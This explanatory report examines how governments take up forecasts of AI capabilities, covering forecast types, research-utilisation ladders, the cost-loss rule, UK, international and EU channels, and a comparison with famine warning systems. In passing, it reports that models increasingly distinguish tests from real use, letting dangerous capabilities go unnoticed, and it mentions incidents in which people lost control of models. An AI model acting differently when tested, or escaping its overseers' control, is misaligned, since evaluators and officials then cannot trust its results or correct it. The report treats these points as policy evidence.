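# How policymakers take up forecasts of AI capabilities

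## What an AI forecast is and what it means to use one

An AI capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or how likely that is. Academics, forecasting websites, think tanks and AI companies publish them. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters often disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and they also disagree about what would count as its arrival.

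Suppose that an official in a labour ministry must decide before the 2026 budget closes whether to pay for a national retraining programme that needs eight years to reach full size. The AI forecasts she has been given offer four dates: about 2030, about 2033, 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, reports all four. She is already late if the first date is right, but if the last is right, most of the people who will need the programme have not been born.

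It is unclear how much forecasts like these change what officials do. Different people who think they change little say that officials don't trust the forecasts, that the forecasts don't address decisions officials have to make, or that officials gain too little by acting early. Some also think policy should not depend on such forecasts, in which case not using them is not a failure.

### Five kinds of forecast

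In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected various milestones, in what was still the most recent large survey of its kind as of early 2026. The median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. In a later chapter, they list the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answers. If the first explanation is right, an official has forecasts of two different things. If the gap is a framing effect, it is evidence that the experts' dates are not very firm.

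High-level machine intelligence is itself slippery. Sarma and colleagues define it once as machines outperforming humans at every task, and elsewhere as systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet the second definition long before the first. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose under the direction of RAND's researchers, who list inconsistent terminology among the faults they had to correct in the drafts.)

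In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI was about 2033 on Metaculus, a website where many people post probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Platforms like this eventually have to settle each question, so they need criteria that can be checked. Such criteria tend to be narrower than what people mean by AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

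A third kind of forecast extends a measured trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models have since exceeded that. These measurements become a forecast when someone extrapolates the trend. The forecast covers only the length of tasks, mostly in software, so officials have to work out for themselves what it implies for AGI or jobs.

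Models of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, base forecasts on inputs. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known one for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, used that as a guide to how much an equally capable AI would need, and projected when developers would have it. Her median was around 2050, but analysts who put newer trend data into such models get central estimates around 2030. The target is usually "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The four dates are for different targets, and the earliest is for what looks like one of the most demanding.

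Finally, a forecast can be a written scenario, a course of events that planners can work with whether or not it has a probability attached. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sketch three paths to 2030 in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Progress could slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In their summary, they call all three plausible and do not rank them. The official would like more than this, but an unranked set of paths may better reflect what anyone knows.

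Sarma and colleagues sort the targets into three stages: the first time a capability exists anywhere, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may not be the same for AI. An official who worries about cyberattacks needs forecasts of the first stage, since a dangerous capability can do harm before it is in wide use. The labour official mainly needs forecasts of the third, and she has almost none.

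Agreeing on definitions would help but not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Degrees and types of use

"Using" a forecast can mean anything from opening an email to cancelling a programme. Scholars of research use have a ladder for this, which Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1980. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, give it six rungs: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. For forecasts, five degrees will do:

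- *Received*: the forecast reaches the official.
- *Understood*: she could explain that 2047 is a median, and what it is the median date of.
- *Cited*: her ministry mentions it in a document.
- *Influential*: it changes which options she considers or how she weighs them.
- *Decisive*: without it she would have chosen differently.

"Uptake" covers every degree of use, so a claim that governments "use" AI forecasts is vague unless we know which degree the speaker means.

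Landry and colleagues surveyed Canadian academics by post in 1998 and analysed data on 1,129 of them in six social sciences. They found that the main barrier was at the first step, passing results on to practitioners at all. The finding is useful, but it is weakened by its reliance on researchers' reports about their own work. The researchers had to say, for instance, whether practitioners had read and understood it, which they were not the best placed to know.

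Landry and colleagues also assume that each rung of the ladder depends on the one below. Policymakers probably often skip rungs when they use forecasts. A minister can act on a date from a headline without knowing what is forecast for that date, and a speechwriter can cite a survey that nobody in the building has read. The definition of the "reference" rung also varies. For Knott and Wildavsky, it meant that research had changed how somebody thought, whereas Landry and colleagues ask about citations, which are much easier to count but are weaker evidence of use.

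A second distinction concerns what the forecast is used for. Landry and colleagues define the three types of use found in the literature. In *instrumental* use, findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. In *conceptual* use, findings give people new ideas or a new understanding of the situation without changing a particular decision. In *symbolic* use, decision-makers use research to legitimate views they already hold. Symbolic use is related to *tactical* use, in which an official points to a study still under way as a reason to do nothing yet.

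Most people picture the first type of use. Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the American government used social research, thought it was the exception. She wrote in 1977 that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she distinguished seven ways of thinking about use and argued that social scientists who understood them would be less disappointed with their influence. If she is right, a search for decisions that depended on an AI forecast will find few and will understate the effect of forecasts. A forecast might, for example, lead a ministry to treat rapid automation as a real possibility, even if no official can name the document responsible.

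This defence can excuse anything, because "it shaped their thinking" is very hard to refute. A citation in a strategy paper looks the same whichever type of use lies behind it, but other evidence can help to tell them apart. If the ministry had settled its plan before the forecast appeared, the citation is probably symbolic. If officials revise the plan when the forecast changes, they are probably using it to choose. The best evidence would show what they would have done with a different forecast, but outsiders rarely see it.

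### Credibility, decision relevance and legitimacy

The most common framework for explaining why officials take up one forecast and not another comes from research on environmental science. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate before it can affect action. They published the argument the next year in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings.

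*Credibility* is how far the user believes that the forecast is technically sound and its source reliable. Few officials can check a model of compute for themselves, so they judge it indirectly, by who took part, what process they followed, and whether the organisation has been right before. An organisation's track record is little help with AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how well its stated probabilities match events.

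*Decision relevance*, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is how much the forecast bears on a choice the user can make. For example, farmers need to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. A scientifically excellent forecast can still arrive too late, or at the wrong scale, for anyone to act on it.

*Legitimacy* is how far the user thinks the forecast was made fairly, with no hidden interest behind it. A forecast can be credible without being legitimate, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. An AI company's forecast may be highly credible because its staff see models that nobody else has seen, but have little legitimacy because the company gains if investors and governments believe it. A forecast from an open public consultation could be seen as fair but lack credibility.

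Cash and colleagues argue that each attribute has a threshold, and that a forecast that falls below any one threshold is likely to fail, however well it does on the other attributes. Their example of missing relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it because the assessors had asked questions of little interest to them. For legitimacy, they point to the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries objected to the shortage of scientists and perspectives from the third world. Fixing one shortfall can also worsen another. Having officials help frame the questions makes the answers more relevant but can make the science look political.

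This vocabulary is good, but it makes a rather weak theory. Cash and colleagues say outright that their point is that the thresholds exist, not where they lie, and that thresholds vary between issues and over time. One can therefore explain any unused forecast afterwards by naming the attribute it must have lacked. Testing whether trust or fit matters more requires cases in which a forecast was strong on one and weak on the other.

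### Lead time and time resolution

Two parts of decision relevance concern time. *Lead time* is the time between a forecast and the event, within which any action must be completed. *Time resolution* is how precisely a forecast specifies timing, whether to the month, year or decade, or only as a rate of change. *Making Climate Forecasts Matter* (1999), a US National Research Council study of seasonal climate forecasts, lists both among the attributes that have to match the user's decision.

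The lead time needed depends on the action. To stop an outbreak of eastern equine encephalitis, health workers kill mosquito larvae in pools of rainwater. The larvae take about seven days to mature, so the workers need to know where the pools are within two days of the rain to have time to take samples and treat the water. The retraining official has the same problem on a longer scale. Her programme needs eight years, so if she starts in 2026, it will be ready in 2034. If mass displacement of workers comes in 2033, the programme will be a year late. If it comes in 2047, she could wait until 2039 to start and still be on time.

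The time resolution a forecast needs also depends on the decision. A gas supplier can plan with an average for the whole heating season, while a fruit farmer may need one for the week or two of pollination. "The 2030s or the 2040s" might be precise enough for a ministry choosing between starting now and starting in ten years, but it is useless to one that has to pick the year in which benefit payments will peak.

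Forecasters also revise their forecasts, but a revision helps only people who have not yet acted. In February 1977 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency, forecast a severe shortage of irrigation water in Washington state's Yakima valley and told farmers with junior water rights to expect 6% of their normal allocation. Some drilled wells, at $25,000 to $250,000 each, and others left fields unplanted. In May the bureau raised the figure to 50%, long after most farmers had made their changes. The junior holders ended up with 70%, enough to protect their crops without drastic measures. The farmers sued for more than $20 million, but the case never came to trial. The forecast was bad because the bureau had left return flow out of its estimate, and the late correction made the mistake much more expensive.

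### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple answer to the question of when to act on an uncertain forecast. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) sets it out for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The paper begins with the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only through the decisions they influence.

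Suppose that protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for protection | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

Protection costs 10 whatever happens. Doing nothing costs 100 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is 100 × *p*. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* is above 0.10. In general, if protection costs *C* and the loss is *L*, the rule is to act when *p* > *C*/*L*.

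Suppose protection costs *C* = 10 and prevents a loss of *L* = 100. At a probability of 0.05, the expected loss is 5, so paying 10 for protection is not worthwhile. At 0.30, the expected loss is 30, so protection saves 20 on average. But it will also be unnecessary seven times in ten, and the prospect of embarrassment over unnecessary spending can move an official's threshold for acting well away from *C*/*L*.

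Disagreement between forecasters therefore matters to the decision only when their probabilities fall on different sides of the threshold. If one forecaster gives 15% and another 60%, the official should take protective action either way. The gap between 4% and 20% is smaller, but there the right decision depends on which forecast the official accepts.

A median date alone is of little use to a decision-maker. If the median is 2047, she learns that the forecasters place half of the probability before that year. The chance that the event happens by 2035 could still be 3% or 25%, and if her threshold for acting is 10%, those two figures call for opposite decisions. Palmer and Richardson provide similar evidence from weather forecasting. They compared a single best forecast of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014 with an ensemble, a set of model runs that yields a probability. The ensemble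 was more useful at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was no more useful than the long-run frequency of rain.

The result applies only partly to AI. Weather forecasters can check after each season whether events they gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time, a match known as calibration. Nobody can do this for AGI, and there is no long-run frequency to use instead. The rule also takes the probability *p* as given, but with AI, people mostly disagree about how large *p* is.

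Even with a trustworthy *p*, the simple version leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that protection only partly works. If retraining would prevent only half of the loss, the official pays 10 to save 50, and the threshold doubles to 0.20. If it would prevent only a tenth, she would break even if the harm were certain and expect to lose money otherwise.

The rule also works by averages, which suits a road authority that decides whether to grit every winter night and can compensate for a wrong call on the next one. An irreversible harm allows no such recovery. Entering a very large *L* brings the threshold close to zero, but the answer then depends almost entirely on a number somebody had to make up. Protective measures can be hard to undo as well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work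 and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The rule assumes a single decision and leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. When there is lead time to spare, waiting a year may be better than acting even if *p* is above the threshold, but once the lead time has run out, waiting is the same as doing nothing.

Lastly, the rule is for a single decision-maker, but governments contain many. The labour ministry's programme may be of little use unless the education ministry changes its courses. If there is an even chance of that change, and the programme achieves nothing without it, the threshold is again 0.20. In other cases, one body issues the warning and others must act on it. Roulston and Smith (2004) altered the model so that users follow fewer warnings as false alarms increase. They found that the issuer can then do better by warning only when the probability is somewhat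 higher than *C*/*L*, because users are more likely to follow the warnings it does issue.

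## How AI forecasts reach governments

Governments get AI forecasts from many sources rather than a single office. An official may get one from foresight staff in her own government, an international panel of experts, a company that has promised to send its forecasts to a regulator, or a podcast. Some forecasters have a stake in what they predict. Very few officials have a duty to reply to a forecast, let alone act on it.

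### Government foresight and testing bodies

Some governments produce their own AI forecasts. In Britain, the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, is responsible for this work. It published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026. The office wrote the scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Staff from twelve departments joined the project's workshops.

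The method dates from 2023, when the office made an earlier set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. They picked five important and uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. The team kept the 13 whose outcomes made sense together, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For 2026 the office made job losses a separate factor, rewrote all the evidence and added one scenario with entirely new themes, partly to give a more balanced picture.

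| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior, routine roles |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, with strong models freely available | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth, with people removed from most tasks | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
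| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment higher still |

The office gives no likelihoods and insists that its five scenarios are not predictions, but they all rest on the prediction that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which the office states outright in its findings. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. None of the scenarios includes a plateau this year. Leaving that out may well be right, but it is still a judgement about the future, and the office attaches no probability to it.

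The labour official in the previous section lacked forecasts about jobs, but these scenarios include some. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, large and sudden shifts in the workforce begin in 2029, and only half of the people replaced find new work. If she started a retraining programme in 2026, it would reach full size five years too late for the first people replaced. In Slow Burn she might hardly need the programme, and the scenarios include no guidance on how to weigh these possibilities against each other.

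Departments can choose whether to use the scenarios. The Government Office for Science suggests that they test a policy against all five, work backwards from the future they would like, or ask what would happen if an assumption failed. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government. The scenarios also have no fixed timetable. The office made the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

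The office says that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios, and it describes one application of the framework in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI capability would be high, because it mainly wanted to know how the British system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It therefore dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, extended the other three scenarios further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector about them. In effect, the department judged which scenarios were likely, which the office had declined to do. The case study is good evidence that officials understood the scenarios and worked with them, but weaker evidence of influence, because it names no health policy that changed as a result.

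The AI Security Institute mostly measures what models can already do. So does its closest American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both can test models before release if the developers agree. Officials may find a test result easier to accept than a date for AGI, since it concerns a model that exists. But a test that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model leaves officials only the weeks before release to respond, or no time at all if other developers' models already have that capability.

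*Foresight on AI* (2025), from the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, offers ten insights about what could shape the technology. It is the first product of a project across several departments, and its stated purpose is to help decision-makers "reflect on the future of AI". This modest goal is realistic if Weiss was right that officials use research mainly to orient themselves. The office is also almost certain to meet it, whatever the government then does.

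### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 because they wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

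The writers have full discretion over the text, which protects them from the governments that commissioned them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, but these members give only technical feedback. The nominating governments listed by Bengio and colleagues include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

The report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps its legitimacy, because a government that dislikes regulation can accept the description of the evidence without conceding anything about what to do. It also makes the report less useful for decisions, since a minister who reads it learns what might happen and which safeguards exist, but needs advice from elsewhere on which ones to fund.

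The 2026 edition added more specific scenarios and forecasts to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. It took them from new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios. The British office sorts its five scenarios into three groups, which match the three paths in Bengio and colleagues' summary.

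The British scenarios and the international report reach the same view, but they are not very independent of each other. The AI Security Institute helped produce both, and the Government Office for Science cites the report as evidence. At least four of the outside experts who advised on the scenarios (Anton Korinek, Sam Manning, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo) also wrote for the report or reviewed it. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but officials should give the two documents less weight than they would give two independent opinions.

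Estimates of AI capabilities can also look further apart than they are. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Four months later, the Government Office for Science, citing METR, put the figure at 12 hours. Most of the difference comes from the success rate, because the 12-hour figure is for tasks that agents complete 50% of the time, while "reliably" implies a much higher rate. The later figure probably also covers newer models. Neither figure is wrong, but a speechwriter who quotes either one without its success rate could badly mislead a minister.

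The report also introduced the term "evidence dilemma", which other writers on AI policy now use. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so policymakers are likely to act either too early or too late. Forecasts could help them decide when to act before the evidence is in, but a forecast that allows for anything between a plateau and dramatic acceleration does little to resolve the dilemma.

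More testing may not quickly resolve the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without conclusive evidence of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can loosen such safeguards later if they prove unnecessary. The dilemma is much more severe for measures that are hard to undo. It is even milder for a duty to report incidents than for company safeguards, because a government can repeal the duty and the reports provide some of the missing evidence in the meantime.

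### Estimates that developers send to the EU

European rules come closest to a legal duty to forecast. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. One way to comply is to sign and follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

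The forecasting commitment is in the Code, not the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, then estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. For example, a company whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks has to estimate when it will have one above tier 2.

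The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes jointly with competitors. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Once a model is on the market, it must reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of the company confirming it.

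This is a better forecast than most officials receive, because it concerns a defined capability and comes with reasons and a plan for what to do when the date arrives. If a signatory company can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead with the model. The AI Office does not have to respond to the estimate.

The weakness is that the company defines the tiers, makes the forecast and decides what counts as acceptable. Two developers can use the same tier number for different capabilities. The estimate is also partly a product plan, since the company decides what to train and when. That should make it more accurate than an outsider's guess, but it gives the company an incentive to be vague. Giving a near date may prompt the AI Office to ask whether the safeguards will be ready, so a distant date is more comfortable for the company, and signatories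 agreed in the Code's preamble that information about future developments is "subject to change". Companies do not have to report afterwards how accurate their last estimate was.

The Commission seems to have noticed some of this. The signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed how to improve these estimates at its third meeting. Digital Watch, in *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, reported a "central proposal" that companies estimate when they will pass their highest tier. The Code had contained that commitment since 2025, and METR (2025) had already published a template for companies with a heading for it. The report's idea of combining forecasts from across the industry does look new. A combined forecast could reduce the effect of one company's optimism or caution, but not of a bias that all the companies share.

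It is unclear who in Brussels would read the companies' forecasts. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly busy with urgent deadlines. They said it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development", and asked the Commission to set up a technical foresight unit and expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so the number of forecasts should be manageable if someone has time to read them.

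The Act also lets outside scientists warn the AI Office about a model. The European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that they serve for two years and may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the panel to send the AI Office a reasoned "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model.

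Both halves of that arrangement are discretionary. *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), part of a later regulation reproduced by Springlex, requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to take measures or close the case. The office can pause the deadline by asking for more information. An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel. A duty to decide is rare among these routes, but this one does not oblige the office to intervene.

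An alert is also not really a forecast, because it concerns a particular model. A panel that expected next year's models to be dangerous would have no obvious grounds for sending one. The panel can still discuss whatever the European Commission puts to it. The Commission convened a special meeting for 9 October 2026 about incidents that had already happened, in which people lost control of models.

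### Forecasting services for officials

Other organisations run forecasting as a service. The RAND Forecasting Initiative grew out of Foretell, a website that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched in 2020, largely with philanthropic money. It works much like Metaculus, but it asks questions chosen because they matter to American officials. Nobody can score "Will China catch up in AI?", so the staff break it into smaller questions with deadlines, such as whether a Chinese company will match a given test result by December.

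This gives officials probabilities from people with a track record, which the scenarios lack. But someone still has to work out what the answers to the small questions imply about the large one. Even if the crowd correctly gives the test result a 70% chance, the official has to decide what that means for catching up. The questions that resolve soon enough to build a track record are also seldom the ones a ministry needs answered for an eight-year programme. Officials don't have to consult the service, so its use depends on whether individual officials have questions and come back for the answers.

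The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. In 2025 it began a panel, funded by philanthropic grants, that regularly surveys several hundred AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, alongside forecasters with strong records on other subjects. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows how they revise their views, which occasional surveys of different respondents cannot do. Some of the institute's work has reached ministers indirectly, through a report by Bengio and colleagues. This may be the more promising route for a research group, since officials already have a reason to read a report that their own governments commissioned.

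RAND also gives the US government advice that avoids dates. Jim Mitre, who runs its division on global risks, wrote a paper with Joel Predd on five national security problems that AGI would pose. They declined to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. When an interviewer at RAND asked Mitre for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said, "To be honest, I don't know." He thought that technologists lacked expertise in national security, and that many security officials had not kept up with where AI might be going. Along with a probability from a forecasting site, those officials need someone to explain what the capability is and why it would matter to them.

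### Public scenarios, testimony and private briefings

Much of what officials hear about the future of AI comes from people they did not commission. Some think tanks publish scenarios in the hope that policymakers will read them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five, written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels using expert consultation and a systematic combination of factors, much like the British office's. Other forecasters write for a wider public. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, in April 2025, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an interviewer the next month that he had read it. Being read is the lowest rung of the ladder, but few forecasts that took other routes have been read at that level of government.

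A vivid story spreads easily for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Readers can remember it because it has a single sequence of events, and journalists can report its dates. The writers may say those dates are very uncertain, but that caveat is easily lost before the story reaches a minister. The Government Office for Science presents five futures at once, which sacrifices most of this reach but makes readers less likely to become attached to any one of them.

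Legislators also invite experts to testify, and governments ask for written comments before they make policy. In these cases officials do ask for the forecast, or at least for an opinion that includes one. They get it once, when the committee or ministry wants it, and the witness or her employer usually pays for it. Testimony is public, so others can challenge it, whereas outsiders can't tell what forecast an official heard in a private briefing, whether she heard another, or what the person giving it wanted.

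Companies use all of these channels, and they forecast their own products. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems able to match Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In the same submission it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a large increase in electricity supply for AI. These measures would probably help Anthropic against competitors or in building its next models, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast could also reasonably ask for them, so an official cannot tell from the submission alone whether the requests reflect commercial interest or sincere belief.

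Companies are often suspected of exaggerating their forecasts to attract investors. This is plausible, but they could also understate their forecasts to regulators, for the reasons that apply to the European estimates. Discounting everything companies say would also lose what their staff learn from unreleased models. Comparing what a company tells different audiences would be a useful check. The AI Office is unusually well placed to do this because it can see both a company's confidential estimate and its public statements, but the Code does not require it to.

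### Comparison with famine warning

Governments have had standing famine warning services for decades. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Its analysts follow rainfall, harvests, food prices and conflict in some 30 countries, and regularly publish maps of expected hunger for roughly the next eight months. USAID paid for the forecasts and was also one of their main users, because it had to decide where to send food aid. Few of the AI forecasts above have a user with money to spend and a related decision to make every season.

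The analysts also share a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which began in Somalia in 2004. UN agencies, charities and other partners now run it with money from several donors. Its five phases are minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

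In each country a working group, usually led by the government, agrees on the phases, and a committee of independent experts reviews any finding of famine. Analysts classify a famine, and governments or senior UN officials decide whether to declare one. FEWS NET uses a compatible scale but does not need the working group's agreement, which matters when a government is reluctant to acknowledge a famine. The findings are meant for those who can send help, such as the government concerned, donors and aid agencies, but none of them has a legal duty to respond.

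The famine system has no more power to compel action than most of the routes by which AI forecasts reach governments, but its phases have a shared meaning. "Phase 4" refers to the same conditions in Sudan as in Haiti, so a donor with a limited budget can compare the two. AI has no such common scale. Companies set their own tiers under the European Code, and the British office's scores from 1 to 5 describe imagined futures relative to one another. A common scale would be harder to build for AI because analysts would have no past cases of the worst phases to use in setting the thresholds. They would probably have to begin with capabilities that can already be tested.

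FEWS NET also shows that a good service can be fragile. In December 2024 it withdrew a famine warning for northern Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel publicly attacked its population figures. Because the objection came from the government that funds FEWS NET, the withdrawal damaged the service's legitimacy, whether or not the figures were right. In late January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET stopped work. Its website went offline, along with years of past data that other analysts relied on. It resumed part of its work around the middle of the year.

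Forty years of experience had not protected FEWS NET, because one government could shut it down for reasons unrelated to the quality of its forecasts. The IPC, which had several donors, kept operating and classified a famine in Gaza in August 2025. But the IPC had used FEWS NET's analysis as one of its inputs, so having two systems gave less protection than it might seem.

The routes by which AI forecasts reach governments are similarly concentrated in London. The British government funds the Government Office for Science and the AI Security Institute, and through the institute it supports half of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. A single change in British policy could weaken three of the main sources of AI forecasts for governments, including governments that have never paid for any of them.

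## The view that forecasts go unused because they are not trusted

An official who doubts a forecast has good reason to ignore it, because she can't apply the cost-loss rule without grounds for believing the probability. The Yakima farmers who drilled wells in 1977 believed a federal forecast and lost a lot of money as a result. On this view, officials who ignore AI forecasts are mostly being sensible. They would act if forecasters could show that their probabilities are reliable and that nobody with a stake in the answer had influenced them.

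The people closest to this position study geopolitical forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that specialists on a region predicted its future hardly better than chance. He later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Keeping Score* (2021), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and his colleagues at Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy centre, argues that rigorous crowdsourced forecasting would help the US government anticipate and prepare for future events. A follow-up, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), urged intelligence analysts to give percentages instead of phrases like "distinctly possible". Horowitz and his colleagues hold the view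 only in part, since they also blame bureaucracy for the fate of earlier American forecasting platforms.

The case is strongest where officials can't check a forecast themselves. If Tetlock is right, a forecaster's qualifications are a poor guide to accuracy. A scored record is much easier to interpret, and it could even help with legitimacy. If an AI company had published forty dated probabilities that scored well, an official could give some weight to its next one without first working out the company's motives. The company could still be honest in those forty forecasts and then skew a more important one.

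### How a forecaster earns a record

Forecasters first need questions with clear answers, such as whether an AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. AGI is much harder to define, so the organisers of a large tournament in 2022 resorted to asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. That question will have an answer, but the answer will depend partly on Bostrom's judgment.

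The forecaster then states a probability, and once the answer is known, someone scores it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

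The score on a single forecast means little, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance and seven of them happen, her average score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% for the same ten events averages 0.25. Exaggeration therefore makes the score worse, and a forecaster who believes 70% can expect her best score by saying so.

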